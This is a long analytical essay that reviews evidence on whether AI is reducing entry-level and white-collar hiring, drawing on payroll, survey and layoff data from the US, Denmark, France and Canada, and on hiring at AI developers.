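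The damage would take years to appear. If firms in an occupation hire a fifth fewer beginners for five years, they will have about a fifth fewer people with ten years' experience a decade later, unless people join from other occupations.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, raised the same concern in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their finding that, in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, the share had hardly changed. The fall is modest, since a share that had averaged 20 per cent would now be between about 18.4 and 19.4 per cent.

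The worry assumes that people can learn a profession only by doing its routine work. They might learn faster with AI as a tutor, or by checking AI's work from the start, though beginners may not know enough to notice its mistakes. A future shortage of experts would also matter less if AI could do their work by then, but that would do little for people who never got a first job.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

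Timing is the most serious problem with attributing the whole gap to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data going back to 2018 from a second group of firms to compare young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. By mid-2020, during the pandemic, the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed. They then lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed, roughly 13 of them by November 2022, before anyone could have used ChatGPT at work.

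Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that only the first 13 points of the decline reversed the pandemic boom. Exposed occupations then fell another 17 points over more than three years, although a correction should have stopped once they were back where they had been in 2018 and 2019.

On these rounded figures, exposed occupations lost about 5 points a year both before and after November 2022. Since the decline did not visibly speed up after ChatGPT's arrival, the argument that AI caused losses depends on assuming that a correction would have stopped at the 2018–19 position. AI is also unlikely to have caused much of the loss in 2023, when few American firms were using it, but it is a more plausible cause of the later losses. A boom that ended in 2020 becomes a less likely explanation the longer the gap keeps widening.

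### Is the cause exposure or education?

Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so the decline might come from something that affects graduates in general, such as pandemic disruption to schools and universities. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. They adjusted similarly for other possible causes.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
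|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Education | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The figures are differences in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25. Adjusting for education is the only adjustment that changes the result much on its own. It halves the estimate for the first group of firms, leaving it barely statistically significant. For the second group, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

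They argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. If AI is best at what universities teach, occupations with many graduates should suffer most, and comparing those occupations only with one another would hide the harm. They therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because almost any decline in graduate jobs would then fit it. Occupations with few graduates provide a better test. Where fewer than 30 per cent of workers had degrees, the most exposed occupations shrank while the least exposed grew, and the difference was visible up to age 30. A bad market for graduates can't easily explain that. Where more than 70 per cent had degrees, young people's employment fell, but the fall differed much less by exposure, which suggests a problem common to graduate jobs.

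### Does the gap exist outside ADP's data?

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and the sample has too many manufacturers and wholesalers and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ADP sample with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. The figures below are the differences between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in young workers' employment growth from 2022 to 2024.

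| Industries | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

For the whole economy, the survey result is small enough to be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree. Most of the difference between them comes from schools, hospitals and government, where, in the survey, young people's employment grew much faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs.

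A flaw in the survey may explain part of this, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration and revised the 2024 population weights. Without weights, the overall gap is −4.7 points, still far from ADP's −13.2. The close match in office-based industries is good evidence that the decline there is real, but the 19 per cent figure can't be applied to all young Americans.

Other sources on hiring report mixed results. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for an effect of AI, since ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Tucker used Census Bureau data on states and industries and found that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's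 release, though some of the trends may have started earlier. Johnston and Makridis, using American data through 2024, found that more exposed sectors gained employment. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since total employment can grow while junior hiring falls.

### Interest rates and the slowdown in hiring

Critics objected to the Canaries paper as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). One objection, from Iscenko and Curto Millet, is that the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates may reduce the hiring of beginners most, because firms take longest to recoup their investment in them.

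Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changes their estimate. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and started to fall. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software and consulting firms. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations makes little difference, so the pattern can't come entirely from technology companies that hired too many people in 2021.

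Another objection is that a general fall in hiring could produce the age pattern without AI. In a 2026 post for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*, Rodgers and Kassens describe a labour market in which firms neither hire nor fire much. That hurts people who don't yet have a job and protects those who do. It also weakens the comparison with experienced workers, because they depend less on new hiring.

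A hiring freeze could even produce the difference between occupations. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers look for a first job at 22 or later, and a freeze would hit this age group hardest in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, although that sample is smaller and more erratic.

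Lambert and Schindler blame remote work, which makes it harder to supervise and teach beginners. In their data from online professional profiles and job adverts, accounting for remote work removes much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP data as closely as they could and found the link remained. The two sources may cover different workers and define "junior" differently.

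Several of these causes could be operating at once. A report described in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) concluded that AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. AI could still be having a smaller effect on the occupations where it is used most.

### Denmark: comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't

Danish data allow researchers to check whether the firms that use AI are the ones with fewer young workers. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded to the survey. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

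The study found that earnings and hours changed by about the same amount for workers who adopted chatbots as for similar workers who didn't. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The estimated effects were also close to zero for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

Employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces, even when the employer also provided its own chatbot and training. Hiring and departures also changed similarly in both groups. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that firms were replacing beginners with chatbots by the end of 2024.

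This finding may not generalize, for three reasons. First, the data end before most firms had AI agents, and the American gap has widened since. Second, about 40 per cent of workers at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots had still used one at work, so the comparison is between more AI use and less. Third, the comparison would miss any effect that reached both kinds of workplace, for instance if employers everywhere stopped recruiting juniors because they expected AI to improve.

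Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger reached a different result for American firms. Using résumés and job adverts, they found a decline in junior employment, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes. They classed a firm as using generative AI if its adverts asked for AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this measures ordinary use of chatbots, which requires no specialist. Both results could be right, because firms that recruit AI specialists may be changing their operations more deeply than firms that give staff a chatbot.

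Work in Denmark did change in ways that earnings and hours don't show. Among chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 17 per cent had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with 8 per cent of other users. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. This supports the view that jobs absorb partial automation, at least for the chatbots of 2024.

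Chatbot users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation, most often IT support or office work, where employers don't insist on particular qualifications. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed workers. People often change occupation for better pay, so AI may not explain the faster growth. Still, Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots gave people access to expertise they lacked.

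That seems to conflict with the codified-knowledge account, in which cheap expertise makes beginners less useful, but both effects could exist. AI can help people with little training do more, but a senior colleague with AI may no longer need them. The effect on employment depends on which arrangement is cheaper for the firm.

### France: fewer hires, but also fewer departures

A study by France's central bank (the Banque de France) and the business school HEC Paris combines official records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. It covers January 2019 to March 2026 and, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), more than 1,500 occupations. The study used a language model to rate how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, considering the expertise involved and the need for physical presence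 or human contact. Translators, journalists and financial analysts were among the most exposed.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports the changes for people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts since November 2022.

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts that ended | −23% | −6% |

The fall in hiring in the exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year, but it has little effect on headcount if departures fall nearly as much. Suppose an occupation used to have 1,000 hires and 950 departures a month. After changes of this size, it would have 720 hires and about 730 departures, so slow growth would become a very slow decline.

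Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues add in *Generative AI*, their summary for the central bank, that firms reporting intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from others in total employment. As in Denmark, comparing occupations suggests an effect of AI that comparing firms doesn't show. However, a firm's total includes workers of all ages, so it could hide a shift from younger to older staff.

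It is also unclear whether firms are hiring less because fewer people leave, or young people are staying because they see fewer openings. Either way, young people without a permanent contract have a harder time getting one.

### Canada: hiring also fell where AI has little use

In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

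If youth hiring falls in jobs unexposed to AI, something other than AI is reducing it. AI could still be adding to the decline in exposed jobs. In France, youth hiring fell in both groups, but nearly four times as much in exposed jobs. A general economic slowdown can explain the decline common to both groups, so AI would need to account for only the difference.

### The missing white-collar jobs

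The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US looked at white-collar workers of all ages. They calculated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019, it would have reached about 33.4 million jobs in 2026. The actual number was about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million, or 4.5 per cent, lower. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

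The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", which agrees with the findings on hiring in the American and French data. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. If we assume that annual growth in white-collar employment after 2019 would have been a quarter of a percentage point lower, the expected number falls by about 0.6 million and the shortfall shrinks to 0.9 million. The calculation also doesn't separate occupations that use AI from those that don't, so it is better evidence that white-collar employment has been weak than that AI is the reason.

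The fall of 700,000 is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a trend. It is a decline of about 2 per cent, whereas employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations in the ADP data grew by about 4 per cent. The two groups overlap only partly, and the periods differ slightly. The ADP sample also includes only firms that survived throughout, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these firms grew faster than the national average, so their result for total employment may be somewhat too optimistic.

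### What design could establish the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, they write that no single study should count as definitive.

ADP's data don't identify firms, so the researchers can't check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that hired fewer beginners. They instead grouped American states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the highest use, and fell least in those with the lowest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because states that use a lot of AI also differ from other states in their industries and living costs.

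Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't can also mislead. A growing firm may buy AI because it can't recruit fast enough, which would hide job losses from AI, and a struggling firm may buy it to cut costs, which would exaggerate them. To establish cause, researchers need some firms to get AI for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

A lottery would be the cleanest way to measure how AI affects the hiring of beginners. Suppose 2,000 firms apply for free AI agents and training, and a government gives them to 1,000 chosen at random. A year later, 60 per cent of the winners use agents, compared with 30 per cent of the others, and the winners have hired 3 per cent fewer beginners. The lottery changed AI use at only 30 per cent of firms, so the reduction at those firms would be about 10 per cent. Interest rates, remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic couldn't explain the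 difference, because they would affect both groups equally.

This experiment would still miss jobs lost at other firms when AI users take their customers. To count those losses, the government could offer AI to most firms in some regions and to few in others, then compare total youth employment between regions. Neither version would capture the effect of firms that stop hiring beginners because they expect better AI next year, since firms can expect that whether or not they won access to AI.

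A cheaper option is to use existing differences in timing, as Chen and Stratton did with delays from security checks and legal approval. Researchers would need to combine those dates with records of every worker's age, occupation and employer. Denmark already has such monthly records, so a new survey there asking when workplaces got AI agents would be a quick way to test whether the results from 2024 still hold.

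## What firms that use AI do with their headcount

Payroll records can show that young people are faring worse in an occupation, but they don't show what employers decided or why. Executives' survey answers, firms' spending records and layoff announcements are more direct evidence of those decisions, although executives have reasons to describe their decisions favourably.

### What executives expect

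*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 American finance executives, conducted around the end of 2025, about how AI had affected employment at their firms and what effect they expected in 2026. Many firms used AI, but few spent much on it. Among firms with fewer than 500 workers, median planned spending for 2026 was $12,500 in total and $357 per employee. Among larger firms, the medians were $300,000 in total and $258 per employee. More than half of the money went on subscriptions, services and training, so most firms were renting AI tools instead of building their own.

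Half of the executives said AI would not replace any roles at their firm, while 44 per cent described roles that it would replace. On average, large firms expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7 per cent in 2026, and small firms expected it to increase theirs by about 0.1 per cent. Scaled up to the whole economy, the answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs, which is less than 0.4 per cent of employment. With the margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 260,000 to 740,000. Three-quarters of the loss would come from finance and high-skill services.

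The executives expected larger changes in the kinds of staff they employ. They expected the share of routine clerical workers to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, mostly at large firms. They also expected the share of technical staff, such as engineers and data analysts, to rise, mostly at small firms. A bank clerk who loses her job may therefore find new openings only at other companies and in work that requires other skills. Executives mentioned AI replacing office and administrative work twice as often as improving it, but for legal work they mentioned improvement about twice as often as replacement.

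Yotzov and colleagues put similar questions to nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. They therefore expect roughly half of the productivity gain to go into producing more and half into employing fewer people. Employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. The executives' answer deserves more weight because they decide how many people to hire, but they find it hard to forecast even a year ahead.

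### Using AI to sell more or to spend less

Baslandze and colleagues calculated AI's effect on revenue per worker from each executive's answers about revenue and employment. The average gain was 0.6 per cent in 2025, and executives expected 1.8 per cent in 2026. Executives gave higher figures when asked directly about output per worker. The researchers think revenue lags behind improvements in the work, as in the productivity J-curve.

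Expected gains in 2026 were about 1.2 percentage points larger at firms that considered new or better products an important reason to invest in AI, and 1.1 points larger at firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Wanting to cut labour costs made no clear difference to the gain, but firms with that aim were more likely to report falling employment. A firm that uses AI to win customers needs people to serve them, which helps explain why many firms see gains without cutting jobs. However, some of those customers may have come from competitors.

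European data show a similar split. *Artificial Intelligence*, a European Central Bank (ECB) post by Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), uses a survey of about 5,000 firms in the euro area. Firms that used AI were as likely to add staff as firms that didn't. Frequent users were about 4 per cent more likely to add staff, but small firms and firms that used AI for research and innovation accounted for the whole difference. The 15 per cent of AI users that wanted to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more.

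*Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) found in the same ECB survey that firms using AI heavily expected to add 2.8 per cent to their workforce over the next year, compared with 0.6 per cent at firms that didn't use AI. The gap shrank from 2.2 percentage points to 1.3 among firms of similar size, industry and country. Lebastard and Sondermann also took each firm's sales, profits and investment into account, and found no marked difference in hiring plans between users and non-users. The two analyses measure plans differently, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap should shrink like this if firms that are already growing tend to use more AI.

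### Did AI make the heaviest adopters grow?

The same problem affects the best-known evidence that AI creates jobs at the firms that use it. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) combined payment records from Ramp with online professional profiles collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. They followed 21,559 American firms and counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. They ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those months and called the top third heavy adopters.

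| | Never adopted | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median growth in staff over the year before adoption | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Staff after adoption, relative to similar firms that adopted later | – | No significant change | +10.2% |

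(For firms that never adopted AI, the staff figures are for December 2024.)

Entry-level employment at heavy adopters rose by 12 per cent, slightly more than their total employment did. In the payroll data, by contrast, employment of young workers fell in exposed occupations. Heavy adopters also added staff in sales, administration, engineering and customer service.

The table shows that heavy adopters were growing more than five times as fast as other firms before they started paying for AI, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared early adopters with firms that adopted AI later and spent similar amounts, much as Chen and Stratton did for engineering teams.

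This removes lasting differences between firms that adopt AI and firms that never do, but not differences in timing. Suppose a start-up raised $5 million, then hired ten people and bought AI subscriptions for everyone. Its headcount would rise faster than that of a similar start-up that raised money and bought AI a year later, even if the AI had no effect on hiring. About a third of all adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. In three of the eleven months tested before adoption, the headcount of future heavy adopters already differed from that of the comparison firms by more than chance would easily explain.

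The size of the result is another reason for doubt. The 10.2 per cent is an average over the two years after adoption, and the estimated gap had reached about 32 per cent after 18 months. A firm that spends $34 a month on AI for each of its 27 staff pays about $900 a month. That spending alone seems unlikely to lead it to hire eight or nine more people within 18 months, although firms may have spent more later.

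The evidence is stronger for the information sector, which includes software and media companies. Heavy adopters there had about 13 per cent more staff than the comparison firms, with no sign that the two groups had diverged before adoption. No other sector had a statistically significant gain. The study is therefore good evidence that heavy AI use didn't make small firms cut staff quickly, but much weaker evidence that it made them grow.

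Even if AI did make these firms grow, total employment could fall. Fortune (2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's objection that adopters may be taking business from firms that don't use AI. If adopters grow from 100 to 110 workers while their competitors shrink from 100 to 85, the industry loses 5 jobs. Kharazian replied that the rest of the study showed neither job gains nor broad job losses, but the study didn't measure what happened to the adopters' competitors.

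Industry data give Brynjolfsson's objection some support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs found weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing, and higher unemployment, in industries with higher AI adoption. Interest rates or earlier over-hiring could also explain that pattern. ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* treats the Ramp study as proof that AI adoption "drives employment growth" and calls on governments to speed up adoption, but neither the Ramp study nor the Goldman finding justifies that conclusion.

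### How many layoffs are due to AI?

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to official figures cited in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By this count, AI accounts for about one layoff in 300.

The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, counts the cuts that employers announce. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of the month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. In November, AI came back "in a big way", Andy Challenger said in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), and consumer goods companies and insurers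 were blaming it too. The total blamed on AI for the year so far was 142,393, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025. The monthly figures probably depend heavily on a few large announcements and on how companies choose to explain them, since AI didn't become much less capable in the autumn and then recover.

Companies give a different answer on New York's official layoff notices. American employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs under laws known as WARN acts. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those who tick the box must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

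Executives have a reason to tell investors that AI caused a layoff, because it sounds better than falling sales or past over-hiring. Giving the same explanation on a government form could bring unwelcome attention from regulators, unions and the press. Announcements to investors may therefore overstate AI's role, and the forms probably understate it. California will soon provide a second source. A law signed in September 2026 requires employers there to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

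Some firms are also cutting staff because of what they expect AI to do. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that, in anticipation of AI, 39 per cent had made small or moderate cuts, 21 per cent had made large cuts, and another 29 per cent were hiring fewer people. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using, according to *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*.

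These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yotzov and colleagues, whose executives mostly reported no effect on employment. The samples may explain part of the difference, since their survey was designed to represent firms in general. Executives may also describe cuts they would have made anyway as "in anticipation of AI". The gap between 21 and 2 per cent is more informative than either number, because the same executives gave both answers. It suggests that firms making large cuts linked to AI are mostly acting on what they expect it to do later.

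### Block, Intuit and Klarna

In the most prominent case, Block's co-founder Jack Dorsey gave AI as the reason for cutting about 40 per cent of the staff in February 2026, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Narayanan and Kapoor instead blamed earlier over-hiring and financial pressure. Their explanation is plausible, because Block still had about 6,000 people after the cut, compared with fewer than 4,000 in 2019. AI could still have influenced how many jobs Dorsey was willing to cut. If Block's sales grow over the next few years without much rehiring, that would support his account.

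Some companies cut jobs to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do those jobs. SIEPR thinks this explains some of the layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. In July 2024 Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced that it would dismiss about 1,800 people, a tenth of its staff, and hire about as many, mainly in engineering, product development and sales. Its chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, said the aim was to invest more in areas such as AI, and that more than 1,000 of those leaving had not met expectations. A count of layoffs includes all 1,800, although the plan would have left the workforce about the same size.

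Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed its decision to use AI in place of customer service agents. In early 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much emphasis on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

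Klarna's AI assistant continued to handle most simple requests, even though people often cite the company as proof that replacing workers with AI fails. Klarna's total staff had also fallen from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because it stopped replacing people who left. The reversal shows that Klarna had misjudged how much customer service work it could move from people to AI, but not that it needed as many people as before.

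### Why firms keep hiring

The best-supported reason is that most firms still use AI for little of their work. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that in late 2025 about 70 per cent of euro-area firms used AI, but only 7 per cent used it intensively. A firm that spends $30 a month per employee on AI subscriptions has probably not redesigned many jobs. This reason becomes weaker as firms use AI for more of their work.

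Growing demand is the next best explanation, at least for small firms. In both the American and the European surveys, the firms that did well with AI while keeping or adding staff mostly used it to develop products or find customers. But the surveys can't distinguish demand that AI created from growth that would have happened anyway, and customers don't buy more of every product that gets cheaper.

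Layoffs have drawbacks that a calculation of saved wages leaves out. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of employees' reviews of their employers alongside companies' financial results, AI investments and layoffs. They found that layoffs made in the name of AI turn the remaining staff against the technology, which offsets the expected gain in productivity. Angelo (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at large companies. About 80 per cent had reduced their workforce, but the cuts were not linked to higher returns. Struggling firms are more likely to lay people off and also more likely to have unhappy staff and poor returns, so the layoffs may not fully explain these findings.

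Managers may also have personal reasons to keep employees. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, suggests that managers like having subordinates, want someone to share the blame and don't want to feel guilty about cutting jobs. Nobody has measured how much these motives matter. They should matter least at firms whose owners watch costs closely or whose competitors have already cut theirs.

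Staff also know things that the firm has never written down. Klarna's experience fits this, as does Chen and Stratton's finding that most code reviewers already knew the code. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues found AI less helpful with high-stakes judgements about a particular case, such as tax strategy. This knowledge protects experienced employees much more than applicants, so it better explains why firms avoid layoffs than why they recruit.

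AI creates some work, because someone has to check its output and connect it to the firm's systems. The clearest evidence comes from software teams, where Chen and Stratton found that labour shifted from coding to review. Lebastard and Sondermann suggest that firms investing in AI hire people to run and support it, but their survey doesn't record what the new recruits do. Checking would support few jobs if one reviewer could oversee fifty agents, as in Gupta and Kumar's bookkeeping example.

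If firms are keeping staff mainly because adoption is unfinished and dismissals are costly, they are mostly postponing job losses. Growing demand and new work could support employment for longer, provided that people still do part of the extra work. Today's headcount is much the same in either case, so the firms that have gone furthest with AI deserve the most attention.

### How a workforce shrinks without layoffs

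A firm can shrink considerably without appearing in any count of layoffs, by replacing only some of the people who leave. In September 2026 American employers hired 5.4 million people, equal to 3.4 per cent of the workforce. At that rate, a firm of 1,000 people hires 34 a month. If 34 also leave each month and the firm hires only 31, it loses 36 jobs in a year. Large firms expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7 per cent in 2026, which is seven jobs at a firm of this size. It could make that reduction by hiring 2 per cent fewer people than usual over the year.

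There is some evidence that firms are doing this. Goldman's Ronnie Walker found that large American companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce when reporting earnings cut their job openings more sharply in 2025 than other companies did, Fortune (2025) reports. Walker found no such relationship between AI exposure and employment across the economy. Goldman also estimated in June 2026 that AI was lowering employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, roughly twice the average number of layoffs in Goldman's count. That estimate comes from a model, but it should include at least some of the people whom firms didn't hire.

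A recession could turn this slow decline into layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. A firm with growing sales can find other work for a clerk whose tasks AI has taken over, but when sales fall it has to cut costs, and that clerk's job is among the easiest to do without.

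Briggs estimates that the transition to AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers. Goldman expects low hiring and few layoffs to continue through 2027, with larger effects in later years. The United States has not yet had a recession with AI in widespread use, so the low number of layoffs so far is only weak evidence of how firms will behave in one. When the next recession comes, the most useful comparison would be between clerical employment at heavy and light users of AI. If it falls by similar amounts at both and recovers at both, Briggs's pattern doesn't apply to AI. If heavy users cut more clerks and don't rehire them when sales recover, those firms were probably keeping the clerks only until a downturn gave them a reason to let them go.

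## What hiring at AI developers shows

AI developers are among the firms that have gone furthest in using AI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, and it has largely replaced ChatGPT for work there. Use at other organisations is lower and more uneven. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the amount of text and code that Codex and ChatGPT produced each month rose more than fiftyfold for the median OpenAI researcher and thirteenfold for the median employee in a legal role.

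Anthropic and OpenAI have both been recruiting fast, even though some leaders of AI developers expect AI to eliminate many jobs. This hiring is hard to explain if slow adoption is the main reason firms keep their staff, because AI developers should then be among the first to need fewer people.

### Staff and revenue per employee grew together

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for its share sale. Revenue per employee was $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier.

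Those figures imply annual revenue of about $35 billion. At $1.4 million in revenue per employee, Anthropic would have needed about 25,000 people to earn that much. It needed far fewer, but still more than twice the roughly 2,300 that Fortune (2025) reported in early December 2025. A firm's headcount grows when its revenue grows faster than its revenue per employee. In a year, Anthropic's revenue per employee grew by a factor of 4.7, while its revenue grew by a factor of more than ten.

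Anthropic's headcount grew by 8 to 9 per cent a month from the end of 2024 to December 2025, and growth continued at about the same rate until September 2026. Over roughly the same period, Claude's share of the new code in the company's products rose from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent.

Revenue per employee is a poor measure of how much each person produces. The research group Epoch AI notes that it depends heavily on the industry, and that financial companies can earn far more per employee than labour-intensive ones. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what it spent on staff. Workers at other companies, who make chips and run data centres, did part of the work behind its revenue but aren't counted in its headcount. Nvidia, which has other companies make its chips, earned $5.1 million per employee in Epoch AI's comparison.

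Anthropic's accounts also show that employment can grow while labour's share of revenue falls. In the first half of 2026, revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, and personnel expenses were about six times as high. Personnel expenses therefore fell from about 46 cents to about 19 cents per dollar of revenue.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report that Fortune (2026) summarises. It planned to hire mostly for product development, engineering, research and sales. This plan is weaker evidence than a count of actual hires, but OpenAI was still recruiting heavily in the summer. The job-tracking service FirstIn counted 749 open roles on 21 August (*OpenAI hiring trends*, 2026), compared with roughly 700 in March.

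AI developers may slow their hiring for reasons other than AI replacing recruits. Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year, then deliberately slowed its hiring to keep standards high. "Talent density beats talent mass", he said, according to Contrary Research. At the time, Claude wrote very little of the company's code.

### Which jobs they advertise

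*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) categorizes the jobs that AI developers were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related roles had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
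| Sales and related roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Of which, helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | – | 12% | – | 7% |

The roles helping customers adopt AI are mostly technical. An engineer might work with an insurer's staff to find a use for the model, then connect it to the insurer's records. The sales share rose by 14 percentage points at Anthropic and ten at OpenAI, and these roles account for six points of each rise. Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers are struggling to make full use of the products.

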